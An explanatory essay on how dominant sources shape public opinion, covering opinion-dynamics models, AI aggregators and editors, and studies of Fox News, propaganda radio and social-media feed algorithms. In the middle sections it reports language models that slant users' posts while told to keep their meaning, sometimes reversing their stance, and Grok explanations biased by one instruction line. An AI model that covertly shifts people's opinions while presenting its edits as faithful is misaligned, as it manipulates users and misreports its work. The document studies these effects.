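Survey evidence suggests that agreement with a source affects trust in it. Gentzkow and colleagues cite a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in which 75 percent of conservative Republicans in the United States trusted news from Fox News, while 77 percent of liberal Democrats distrusted it. The two groups would not differ so much if they had judged Fox News only by its accuracy on the same checked claims. However, they may have checked different claims or relied on the opinions of people around them.

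Weekly use of AI chatbots for news has risen from 7 to 10 percent worldwide, according to the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, as covered in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Among active users, 44 percent trust AI-generated news, but only 4 percent regularly click through to the original sources. People can check answers in other ways, so the 4 percent figure doesn't measure how often users detect errors, but it does suggest that much of their trust isn't based on checking.

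Trust restrains a dominant source when people can test its claims against something it does not control, such as their own experience or an independent outlet, and when they allow for undetected lies. If they test its claims against views the source has already shaped, trust entrenches it instead.

The same people and the same source can settle into lasting trust or lasting distrust, depending on their history. In the earlier example with anchoring of 0.05, a source at 80 moved the public's average from 20 to about 59. Suppose people listen to the source only while it is within 30 points of their average. If they already listen and their average is 59, the gap is 21, so they continue to trust it. If their average starts at 20, the gap is 60, so they never begin to listen.

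A scandal could move them from one state to the other, but only if it lasts. While people ignore the source, their anchors pull them back towards 20, closing 5 percent of the remaining distance at each step. After five steps they are at about 50.4, just close enough to the source to start listening again when the scandal fades. After six they are at 48.9 and will never again listen to a source that stays at 80, though a more moderate message could still win them back.

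## What changes when the source is an AI system that learns from its audience?

A broadcaster that stays at 80 can lose its audience for good, but an AI system's position can change because its developers keep training it on what people write. People also use AI to write to each other and to interpret each other's posts, so it can influence conversations that a broadcaster could only compete with.

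### Summarising people's opinions back to them

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI system to DeGroot's rule. Each person starts with a noisy estimate of some unknown quantity, such as the risk of a medicine, and gets no further evidence. The system, called an aggregator, publishes a summary $z$ of what people currently believe, and people mix it into their own opinions:

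$$z(t+1) = \rho\,z(t) + (1-\rho)\sum_j v_j\,x_j(t)$$

$$x_i(t+1) = (1-b_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + b_i\,z(t)$$

The training weight $v_j$ measures how heavily the training data represent person $j$, and $b_i$ is the share of attention that person $i$ gives to the summary. The parameter $\rho$ is the share of the old summary kept at each update, so a low $\rho$ means fast updating. The first summary is a weighted average of people's starting estimates, so the aggregator adds no estimate of its own.

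Everyone eventually agrees. All the starting estimates are equally reliable, so the best consensus would be their plain average. The learning gap is the distance between this average and the actual consensus, and the aggregator helps if it makes the gap smaller.

Acemoglu and colleagues then divide people into a majority island and a minority island, with more links within each island than between them. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority and a link is five times as likely within an island. The minority then gives 29 percent of its attention to the majority, which gives only 9 percent of its own to the minority. Without AI, the majority's starting estimates carry 76 percent of the weight in the consensus instead of the ideal 67 percent.

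An aggregator that gives the majority more than 80 percent of the training weight always widens this gap, and the gap grows with segregation. Favouring the minority does not reliably fix the problem. The table, calculated from the formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues, covers a case where the majority gets only 40 percent of the training weight, everyone gives the summary 5 percent of their attention, and $\rho = 0.5$.

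| How many times likelier a link is within an island | Majority's weight without AI | Majority's weight with AI | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 67% | 65% | 67% |
| 5 | 76% | 70% | 67% |
| 200 | 80% | 47% | 67% |

The aggregator helps at moderate segregation, but it overcorrects when the islands are either well mixed or almost separate.

A designer who knew the network and everyone's reliance on AI could always find training weights that help. In practice nobody knows these exactly, so Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether a single set of weights can help across a range of networks and patterns of use. They prove that such weights exist only if the aggregator updates slowly enough, with $\rho$ above a threshold that is always at least one half.

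An example with the same two-to-one majority, links 50 times as likely within an island as between islands, and $\rho = 0.5$ shows why fast updating fails. If hardly anyone in the majority uses the system, AI helps only if the majority has less than 11 percent of the training weight, because otherwise the minority mostly hears the majority's views repeated. If the majority relies on the system almost completely and the minority ignores it, the majority must have more than 91 percent, because otherwise the minority's views take over. No training weights meet both conditions.

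A slow aggregator avoids this conflict because its summary stays close to people's first estimates, which it collected before conversation distorted them. If links are between 5 and 50 times as likely within an island as between islands, the threshold is about 0.984, so the system may replace only about 1.6 percent of its summary per step. This limit is very strict partly because the test includes such extreme patterns of use.

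Slow updating is also safe only if the first summary is fair. If everyone gives the system the same attention $b$ and it starts from a position of its own, that position has a long-run source weight of

$$\frac{b}{b + 1 - \rho}$$

This is the earlier formula for a source that gradually adapts to its audience. With $b = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.984$, the weight is 86 percent. The slow adaptation that protects people's original information would therefore also preserve a bias that the developers built in.

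Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global aggregator with several local ones. They assume there are two topics and only one island has first-hand knowledge of each. Each local aggregator learns only from the island that knows its topic, and that island relies on the aggregator more than the other island does. Local aggregators always improve learning compared with having no aggregator, and replacing them with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic.

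In the proof, the ideal consensus for each topic gives all the weight to the informed island. A global aggregator uses the same training weights for both topics, so if the first island gets 70 percent of the weight, the errors are 30 percent on the first topic and 70 percent on the second. The two errors add up to 100 percent however the weight is split. With local aggregators they add up to less, so the global system must do worse on at least one topic.

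This is a good argument against using the same training weights for every topic, but a weaker one against having a single system. The argument would not apply to a global model that learned to rely on doctors for medicine and on farmers for soil.

### Editing what people say to each other

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, the AI stands between people and changes how they perceive each other's opinions. The simplest version changes an opinion $x$ into

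$$f(x) = m\,x + (1-m)\,\nu$$

where $\nu$ is the position that the AI leaves unchanged and $1-m$ is the strength of its pull. If $m = 0.9$ and $\nu = 0.8$, a post that expresses an opinion of 0.4 reads as 0.44.

Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with anchoring $a$, this editing has the same effect as the earlier stubborn source would if it were at $\nu$ and received a share $1-m$ of the attention left over from anchoring. Tsirtsis and colleagues call the AI an "invisible neighbor" because it influences people as another contact would, while they believe they are hearing only their friends.

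Editing everyone's starting opinions once would shift the average by $(1-m)(\nu - \bar{x}(0))$, where $\bar{x}(0)$ is the average starting opinion. In the long run the shift can be larger, because people respond to edited posts and the AI then edits their responses. If everyone has the same anchoring and exerts as much influence as they receive, the long-run shift is the one-off shift multiplied by

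$$\frac{1-a}{a + (1-a)(1-m)}$$

This factor is above 1 only if $m(1-a) > a$, so with strong anchoring the long-run shift is smaller than the one-off shift. With $a = 0.3$ and $m = 0.9$, the factor is about 1.9, and a public that starts at an average of 0.4 moves to about 0.48 if $\nu = 0.8$. With $a = 0.05$, the factor is about 6.6, and the same public moves past the midpoint to 0.66.

An AI that edits posts may also reach people who would ignore a broadcaster. With a confidence bound of 0.2, someone at 0.4 would ignore a source at 0.8 but would listen to a friend whose post the AI had moved from 0.4 to 0.44. A broadcaster would have to adjust its message step by step to have the same effect.

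### Do language models change the opinions they edit?

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine language models from five families on 13 contested topics. The models either improved a human-written post or turned a human-written argument into a post, with instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

The models shifted opinions in a consistent direction on most topics. When Google's small Gemma model, gemma-3-12b-it, improved posts, it moved them towards the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism. The main analysis left out edits that reversed the author's stance, since people would be unlikely to publish them. How often such reversals happened is still revealing:

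| Topic | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 32% | 0.2% | 21% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 22% | 2% | 11% |

In one case, a different model took a sarcastic post about melting ice, tagged as calling climate change a hoax, and rewrote it as a sincere call for climate action.

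Some apparent bias could come from the classifiers, which correctly classified 82 to 93 percent of human-written texts, depending on the topic. They might score a rewrite as more favourable just because it is polite. But adding a conservative or liberal viewpoint to Gemma's instructions shifted its edits in the expected directions, which suggests that the scores do measure opinion, though human readers have not yet checked them.

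Asking a model for its opinion is a poor substitute for testing how it edits posts. The correlation between stated opinions and edits was only 0.41, and on atheism the models expressed a favourable view but tended to make posts less favourable to it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then applied Gemma's measured edits in a simulated Twitter network of about 81,000 users. When 60 percent of users let the AI edit their posts about abortion, average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, the largest value from many settings. In the linear model, a factor that large would require anchoring of about 0.1 or less, which means people are only weakly attached to their original views.

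Platforms can also change the direction of the bias. On X, the platform's AI model, Grok, can explain a post to the reader. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated this feature from X's published instructions and applied it to 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Each explanation contained three claims, and five repetitions produced 1,170 claims, which another AI model classified. For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of the claims supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post and 4 percent opposed it. Support was an estimated 24 percentage points higher for pro-life posts, with a 95 percent interval from 9 to 38.

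Most of this difference came from a single guideline for Grok to give truthful insights, "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Including it raised the difference by 20 points. Without it, the differences in support and opposition were both statistically insignificant. This is good evidence that one sentence of instructions can slant an AI's explanations. But the audit covered only one topic and posts from 2016, and it did not measure whether the explanations changed anyone's mind.

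### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that AI models and their users could lock each other into false beliefs, because the models learn beliefs from people and repeat them back with added authority. They use "lock-in" to mean a state in which some beliefs become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade away.

In this model, $n$ people repeatedly measure an unknown quantity, each with some random error. Each person has an estimate and a level of confidence in it. The AI combines everyone's estimates, counting each person's confidence at a fraction $\lambda_1$ of its stated value. People then add the AI's view to their own evidence, counting the AI's confidence at a fraction $\lambda_2$. They mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source even though its view already includes their own, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

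On each round trip through the AI, existing confidence is multiplied by $n\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Lock-in occurs if

$$n\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people and both fractions at 0.05, each echo is a quarter as strong as the one before, and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. With both at 0.2, confidence quadruples on each round trip. New measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so they soon have almost no influence, and people keep believing whatever the early measurements suggested.

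Qiu and colleagues call this condition relatively weak because, with 100 people, the fractions need to be only slightly above 0.1. That depends on the AI adding up its users' confidence. If it averages their confidence instead, $\lambda_1$ is $1/n$, and lock-in requires $\lambda_2 > 1$, which means people trust the AI more than their own evidence.

The theorem is also weaker than the word "false" suggests, because it shows only that the final belief will not be exactly right. With 100 people and both fractions at 0.2, the early measurements largely average out, and the typical final error is less than a tenth of the error in one measurement. A seriously false belief would need some bias that people or the AI had from the start. The more worrying result is that people could no longer correct such a belief.

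Qiu and colleagues tested whether language could produce the same effect by having GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people and an authority that summarised their beliefs. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the opinion scale. Averaging alone would not produce this, so something else must have influenced the group, possibly the model's own lean. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) identifies this lean as a general difficulty in interpreting such simulations.

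The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. Their main measure covers only concepts related to morality, politics or religion. They tested two predictions:

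- Diversity should fall over time. It fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.
- The trend should turn downward when a newly trained version replaces an old one. On the main measure it did so at all three updates, but other measures gave mixed results for one of them.

Among the most active 1 percent of users, diversity fell after updates on all six measures, controlling for who the users were and when they wrote. Only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure was not.

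This is weak evidence for lock-in. A new chatbot version differs from the old one in its abilities as well as its training data, so people may start using it for different tasks as soon as it is released. The topics people raise with a chatbot are not a direct measure of their beliefs, and those topics can narrow without anyone adopting a false belief. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments.

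### Which of these is capture?

In Acemoglu's model, the final consensus is made up entirely of people's own starting estimates. The aggregator changes how much each person's estimate counts, which can be very unfair to a minority, but its own long-run source weight is zero unless it starts with a bias. The editor's weight is above zero, and with $a = 0.3$ and $m = 0.9$ its position makes up 19 percent of the public's average opinion. The editor is therefore the only one of the three that captures opinion in the strict sense. Lock-in does not necessarily favour anyone's position, but it would preserve the effects of capture by making people unresponsive to new evidence.

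Tsirtsis and colleagues keep the AI editor's bias fixed. If developers instead retrained the AI so that $\nu$ moved towards the public's average, the bias would eventually disappear, provided that people's anchors stayed fixed. The anchors would bring the public's average back to where it started, and the AI would end up there too. If the company held half of $\nu$ at a chosen position and let the other half follow the public, the AI's long-run weight would be 10 percent instead of 19. Learning from an anchored audience therefore weakens capture, and the remaining capture depends on the part of the AI's position that retraining does not change.

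All three models include a single AI system in their main versions. Adding competing systems would help only if their biases differed, and the tests found similar biases in models from different developers, possibly because they were trained on much of the same internet text. Personalised systems would change the lock-in result more than Qiu and colleagues suggest when they argue that personalisation only shrinks the echo chamber to one user. With $n = 1$, the condition for lock-in becomes $\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$, so the user or the AI must give more weight to the other's view than to its own.

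The assumption that bias is uniform is less realistic. On abortion, Gemma's edits favoured the pro-choice side, while Grok's explanations favoured the pro-life side. Someone who wrote with Gemma and read Grok's explanations would be exposed to both biases, which might partly cancel out.

In the main versions of the models, people also cannot leave these systems. In reality, they can stop using AI, and companies can withdraw it, as LinkedIn did in 2026 with its tool for improving posts. In one variation, Tsirtsis and colleagues made people less likely to use AI as their opinions became more extreme. The stronger this tendency was, the further average opinion moved in the direction of the AI's bias, a surprising result that they do not explain.

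People who stop using an AI editor also escape its influence less fully than people who switch off a broadcaster, because they still read posts that other people's AI has edited. Lock-in is easier to escape in principle, because people would only need to know that the AI had learned from them and give its agreement less weight.

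## How far have real dominant broadcasters moved opinion?

In the averaging models, a lone broadcaster eventually brings everyone who has no anchoring to its own opinion. The effects of real broadcasters are hard to measure, though, because people choose what to watch. In 2000, 37.5 percent of Fox News viewers in the United States called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2 percent of other people. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) point out in *The Fox News Effect* that these figures cannot show whether the channel converted some of its viewers or Republicans preferred it from the start.

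### Accidents of reception

Ideally, a researcher would choose at random which towns received a channel. Terrain sometimes produces something close to random assignment, because a ridge can block the signal to one of two towns equally far from a transmitter. Researchers use engineering software to calculate each town's signal strength with the real terrain and again as if the ground were flat, then compare towns that would have had the same signal on flat ground. They also account for altitude and ruggedness, because people in mountain towns may vote differently for other reasons.

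The spread of Fox News across American cable systems provides another natural experiment. The channel launched in October 1996, when cable companies had room for only a limited number of channels, and they signed agreements with it at different times. By November 2000, one large company offered Fox News in 32.5 percent of its towns and another in only 7.5 percent, so neighbouring towns often differed in whether they had it. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns and checked that those with Fox News had not already been moving towards the Republicans before the channel existed.

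To estimate how watching the channel affects votes, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used its number on the local cable system. People watch a channel slightly more if its position is favourable, for reasons unrelated to politics, so the researchers could estimate how votes respond to that change in viewing. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Yurukoglu stresses that the position matters only as a measuring tool.

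### The persuasion rate

A channel that few people watch can't change many votes, however persuasive it is. The persuasion rate allows for this. It is the percentage of people exposed to a message, and not already convinced, whose behaviour it changes:

$$f = \frac{y_T - y_C}{(e_T - e_C)\,(1-y_0)}$$

Here $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of people who do what the source wants in places with and without it, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares exposed, and $y_0$ is the share who would have done it anyway. Suppose 20 percent of people in one town watch a new channel, and nobody in a similar town can. The channel's favoured party wins 41.2 percent in the first town and 40 percent in the second. The persuasion rate is then

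$$\frac{0.412 - 0.40}{0.20 \times 0.60} = 10\%$$

The formula subtracts $e_C$ because the comparison group usually has some exposure too. About half of the Fox News audience watched it through something other than local cable, possibly satellite. DellaVigna and Kaplan also adjust for turnout, since persuading a Democrat to switch parties changes the vote margin by two, while persuading a nonvoter to vote changes it by one.

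DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that had it. Nationally this was around 200,000 votes, which they think probably decided the 2000 election. The persuasion rate is 3 to 8 percent if viewers are people who remember watching in the past week, and 11 to 28 percent if they are people whose diaries show at least one full half-hour. The second rate is higher because the same effect on votes is divided among a smaller audience.

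These rates are not unusual. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate a rate of 11 percent for an experiment that gave people free subscriptions to the *Washington Post*, and 4 to 26 percent for canvassers and callers who urged nonvoters to vote.

Some of the Fox News effect came from turnout, which does not require anyone to change their opinion. *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, a later chapter by DellaVigna and Kaplan, therefore calculates separate rates for Democrats who switched and nonvoters who turned out. Turnout probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but vote share alone can't show how much of it was persuasion. Fox News also raised the Republican vote by 0.7 percentage points in Senate races, most of which it did not cover directly, so its influence went beyond one candidate.

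An early draft of the Fox News study found no effect, which would be a reason for caution if Martin and Yurukoglu had not confirmed the approximate size of the later result with new data. They estimate that watching Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among the viewers affected. The effect grew between 2000 and 2008 as the channel gained viewers and became more conservative. Their model implies that without Fox News, the Republican share would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and about six points lower in 2008. The six-point figure is much less certain than the 0.3-point estimate because it extrapolates from a few extra minutes of viewing to the removal of an entire channel.

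### Where people had few other sources

Fox News entered a market with several established broadcasters, and its effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels. Broadcasters with fewer rivals have sometimes had larger effects.

In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three quarters of the population could receive it. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, in *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), compared areas with and without its signal and found that NTV lowered the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3. The government party was only a few months old, so few voters can have had a settled attachment to it, and in the models' terms their anchoring on this question was probably weak.

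In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and colleagues found that while Germany's democratic government controlled political news on the radio, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with reception. The Nazis took over the broadcasts after Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and by the election five weeks later the effect had reversed. Radio later helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. The quick reversal is evidence that the content of the broadcasts mattered, not just access to a radio. It also suggests that the earlier broadcasts had not created a majority that could sustain itself.

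The most extreme case is RTLM, a Rwandan radio station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used differences in reception caused by Rwanda's hills to estimate the station's effect on the number of people later prosecuted for violence in each village. He attributes about 51,000 of some 509,000 perpetrators, or 10 percent, to the station. Another station that did not call for genocide had no such effect.

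The estimated effect was proportionally much larger for organised militias than for other civilians. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the broadcasts added 6,000 militia members in villages that received them and 16,000 more through those villages' influence on their neighbours. Together these are 29 percent of the 77,000 people prosecuted for militia violence. The broadcasts also account for an estimated 29,000 or so of the 432,000 people prosecuted for less organised violence, or 7 percent, and this violence did not spread between villages in the same way. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the two groups differ because the station persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited people face to face.

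This is strong evidence that a broadcast can affect people who never hear it, but weaker evidence about opinion. RTLM also made it clear that the government would not punish people who killed Tutsis or took their property, so some listeners may have joined in without changing their view of Tutsis. The study also measures where the signal reached rather than who listened, and the two can differ a good deal in a poor country where some households have no radio.

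### Audiences that resist, and audiences that do not tune in

Fox News had a smaller effect in Republican districts. DellaVigna and Kaplan suggest this is because those districts had fewer non-Republicans left to convince. DeGroot's rule, under which a source moves people further if they start further away from it, could also explain the result, but less simply.

Evidence from Ukraine contradicts the rule more directly. Because of the terrain, Russian television reached some Ukrainian settlements near the border but not others nearby. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, studied its effect on the two national elections of 2014, held after Russia annexed Crimea. The broadcasts persuaded people who already leaned towards Russia, but either had no effect on people hostile to it or made them more hostile. Pro-Russian candidates gained overall because the region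 had historically supported them, but the population became more polarized. A survey showed that viewers' attitudes changed as well as their votes.

The same programme could therefore gain votes for a source in one region and lose them in another. Adena and colleagues found a similar pattern in Germany, where antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired in places without one.

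Bounded confidence can explain why opponents ignore a source, but not why they move away from it. That requires a rule under which people are repelled by views they strongly dislike, and most of the single-source models in earlier sections have no such rule. Preference for agreeable sources explains why a source most easily persuades people who already agree with it, since that agreement is why they trust it.

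People may also watch a source without adopting its politics. Most East Germans could receive West German television, but reception was poor around Dresden. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller used this difference in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) and found that West German television made East Germans more satisfied with life under the communist regime. They argue that viewers watched it mainly for entertainment, which made life in the East easier to bear. A model that placed West German television at the anti-communist end of an opinion scale would have predicted the opposite.

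People may also ignore a source that is available to them. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead students to read politically sensitive news. When the researchers temporarily encouraged some of them to read foreign news, those students kept reading it afterwards, and their knowledge, beliefs and attitudes changed substantially. They passed on only a little of what they learned to other students.

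A censor can therefore allow a rival source and still face little competition from it. The experiment also shows that low demand need not be permanent. A model that gives each source a fixed share of attention leaves out both possibilities.

### Effects that outlast the difference in exposure

Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, reached about half of Italy's population in 1985 and 98 percent by the end of 1990. It broadcast light entertainment and had no news programmes until 1991. Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compares places that received Mediaset early with similar places that received it later. In the 2017 version of the study, early access raised his party's vote share by an estimated 1 percentage point or so. The gain lasted through five elections, until 2008.

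The one-point effect measures only the difference made by having Mediaset a few years sooner. The effect was close to 10 points among people who first had access before age 10 or at 55 and over, the groups that watched the most television. The children grew up with weaker reading and number skills and less interest in politics, and Berlusconi's party was especially popular among voters like these. The older viewers became attached to Mediaset and later watched its news, which favoured him.

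In 2013 the effect on Berlusconi's party disappeared, but places with early access gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party. The two parties had different ideologies but a similar populist style. Early television therefore seems to have made people more receptive to populist politicians instead of moving them towards a fixed position.

Averaging with fixed anchors does not easily produce such a long effect. Suppose two towns have anchoring of 0.05 and the same original views, and from 1990 both give a source a tenth of their remaining attention. Any difference between their average opinions is multiplied by $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$ at each step. If a step lasts a year, only 6 percent of the difference remains after 18 years. The Italian gap could have lasted because early viewing shifted people's anchors, or because it changed how they responded to later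 messages, and the second explanation fits the results for children better.

The evidence does not establish hysteresis, however. Mediaset stayed on the air, so nobody could observe whether its influence would have lasted without it. The same problem applies to Fox News, which was still broadcasting between 2000 and 2004, when its effect did not shrink. DellaVigna and Kaplan treat the lack of decline as evidence against one kind of rational learning, in which the effect fades as viewers discover the channel's bias.

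### From a persuasion rate to a source weight

A persuasion rate converts directly into the weight of a source over the period that researchers observed. Let a share $e$ of the population hear a source that wants everyone to vote for one party. If $f$ is the persuasion rate and $y_0$ is the share who would have voted for that party without the source, the new share is

$$y = y_0 + e f\,(1-y_0) = (1-ef)\,y_0 + ef \times 1$$

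This has the same form as DeGroot averaging with a stubborn source at 1 whose weight is $ef$. In the earlier two-town example, that weight is $0.20 \times 0.10$, or 2 percent.

The extra audience that Fox News gained from local cable in 2000 had a weight of 0.4 to 0.7 percent, acquired over at most four years. Both definitions of a viewer give the same weight, because a larger audience goes with a proportionally lower persuasion rate. If people had no anchoring and the channel moved them at the higher rate in every four-year period, the channel would take almost 400 years to close half of the gap. This still counts as eventual capture in DeGroot's model, but that has little practical meaning for any real channel.

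The 2008 estimate gives a very different figure. If Fox News added about six points to a Republican share that would otherwise have been about 40 percent, its weight was about 10 percent. If it had a new effect with that weight in each election, it would close half of the gap in 28 years. But the six points may be most of what the channel could ever achieve with that audience and slant. We can't tell which is true from votes at one election, because strong anchoring and a short exposure can both keep an effect small.

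The next table gives an example of this difficulty. Suppose everyone follows the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with one step a year, and a source's weight is observed to reach 1 percent after four years. All three rows fit that observation exactly.

| Anchoring $a$ | Share of remaining attention needed | Weight after 4 years | Weight after 40 years | Long-run weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1% | 9.6% | 100% |
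| 0.05 | 0.28% | 1% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.57% | 1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Researchers would need to follow the same populations for much longer, or watch what happens after a source disappears, to tell these rows apart. Even then, the anchors might move, as they may have in Italy. The conversion also treats a vote as if it were an opinion, but a broadcast can move many committed opponents slightly closer to its position without changing any votes, or change several votes by barely moving a few undecided people.

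Conversation also makes a broadcaster's direct effect hard to measure. Suppose a channel raises a party's vote by 2 points in the town that receives it, and viewers' conversations raise it by half a point in the next town. Comparing the two towns shows an effect of only 1.5 points. By contrast, conversation within the first town inflates the estimate of direct influence, because the measured persuasion rate includes people who never watched but heard the message from those who did. The model's $b$, the attention people give directly to the source, could therefore be well below $ef$. In Rwanda, unusually, the researcher measured influence between villages, and found that it mattered for one kind of violence but not the other.

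None of these broadcasters brought a whole population to its position during the years studied. This is evidence against models in which any persistent source wins quickly, but it is weaker evidence about a source that reaches everybody, because the method needs a comparison group that did not receive the broadcast. Almost every Italian could watch Mediaset by the end of 1990, so the 1-point estimate leaves out any effect it had equally on all of them after that.

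## What have experiments on feeds, chatbots and social influence measured?

Studies of broadcasters depend on comparisons with places the signal didn't reach. On social media, each user has a separate feed, so researchers can create a comparison group by changing some users' feeds at random. They can also remove an influence and see whether opinions return to what they were.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

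In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed the newest posts from accounts they followed, while the algorithmic feed ranked posts and added some from other accounts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two feeds, chosen at random. The experiment measured the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who had used the algorithmic feed. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who kept their original feed.

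| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. The estimates are imprecise, however. The 95 percent interval for the 5.5-point effect runs from 0.8 to 10.2. Neither switch detectably changed people's party identification or affective polarization (hostility towards the other party). Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift in attitudes, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

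About 20 percent of people who stayed on the chronological feed considered the investigations unacceptable. The algorithm's persuasion rate was therefore about 7 percent, meaning it persuaded about 7 percent of those who would otherwise have disagreed. This is within the lower range of estimates for Fox News, but a survey answer about current events is probably easier to change than a vote.

Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts from news organisations made up 27 percent of the chronological feed and 11 percent of the algorithmic one. Posts by political activists made up 22 percent of the chronological feed and 27 percent of the algorithmic one. The share of conservative posts was about 3 percentage points higher in the algorithmic feed, and the share of liberal posts was 1 point higher.

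People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Those feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, and Gauthier and colleagues think this is why their opinions did not change back.

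The list of followed accounts thus preserves the effect, as imitation does in the Ising-type models. The algorithm changed the weights $w_{ij}$, and users made the change last by clicking "follow". The simulations of link recommendations described earlier produced the same kind of persistence.

Changes to follow lists may not be the whole explanation, because only about 4 more people in every 100 followed any conservative account, while 5 to 7 in 100 changed their answers to the questions on Trump and Zelensky. People who already followed conservatives may have added more of them, but the data on what participants saw come from a small group. A larger problem is that nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The tests of switching it on and switching it off used different people, who had chosen their original feeds themselves. The asymmetry remained after adjusting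 for age, education and other measured characteristics, but people who choose a chronological feed might also be easier to influence for reasons the survey did not measure.

### Why the Meta experiments found no effect

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Related experiments on Meta's platforms removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, and these did not detectably change attitudes either.

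Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when a feed algorithm is switched off, although many people took their results as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence. If users had spent years following accounts that the algorithm suggested, a chronological feed would still have shown them those accounts. On X, the same test also found no effect, even though switching the algorithm on had one.

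Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation, because leaving also removes the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, deactivation during the 2020 election reduced reported support for Trump, although the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

The asymmetry can therefore reconcile the two sets of results, but so can differences between the platforms. X in 2023 and Facebook in 2020 had different owners, algorithms and amounts of political content, so Facebook's algorithm may have had no effect on attitudes in either direction. Choosing between these explanations would require an experiment that switched Facebook's algorithm on for people who had never used it.

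### Reordering hostile posts

Researchers can also alter feeds without the platform's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025 under another title) describes an experiment in which 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan hostility, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged those with at least four. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

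On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. These effects are similar in size, even though the first group saw 91 percent fewer flagged posts and the second only 23 percent more. Either a few extra hostile posts matter more than the ones people usually see, or the estimates are too noisy to show the difference. The intervals around both estimates come close to zero.

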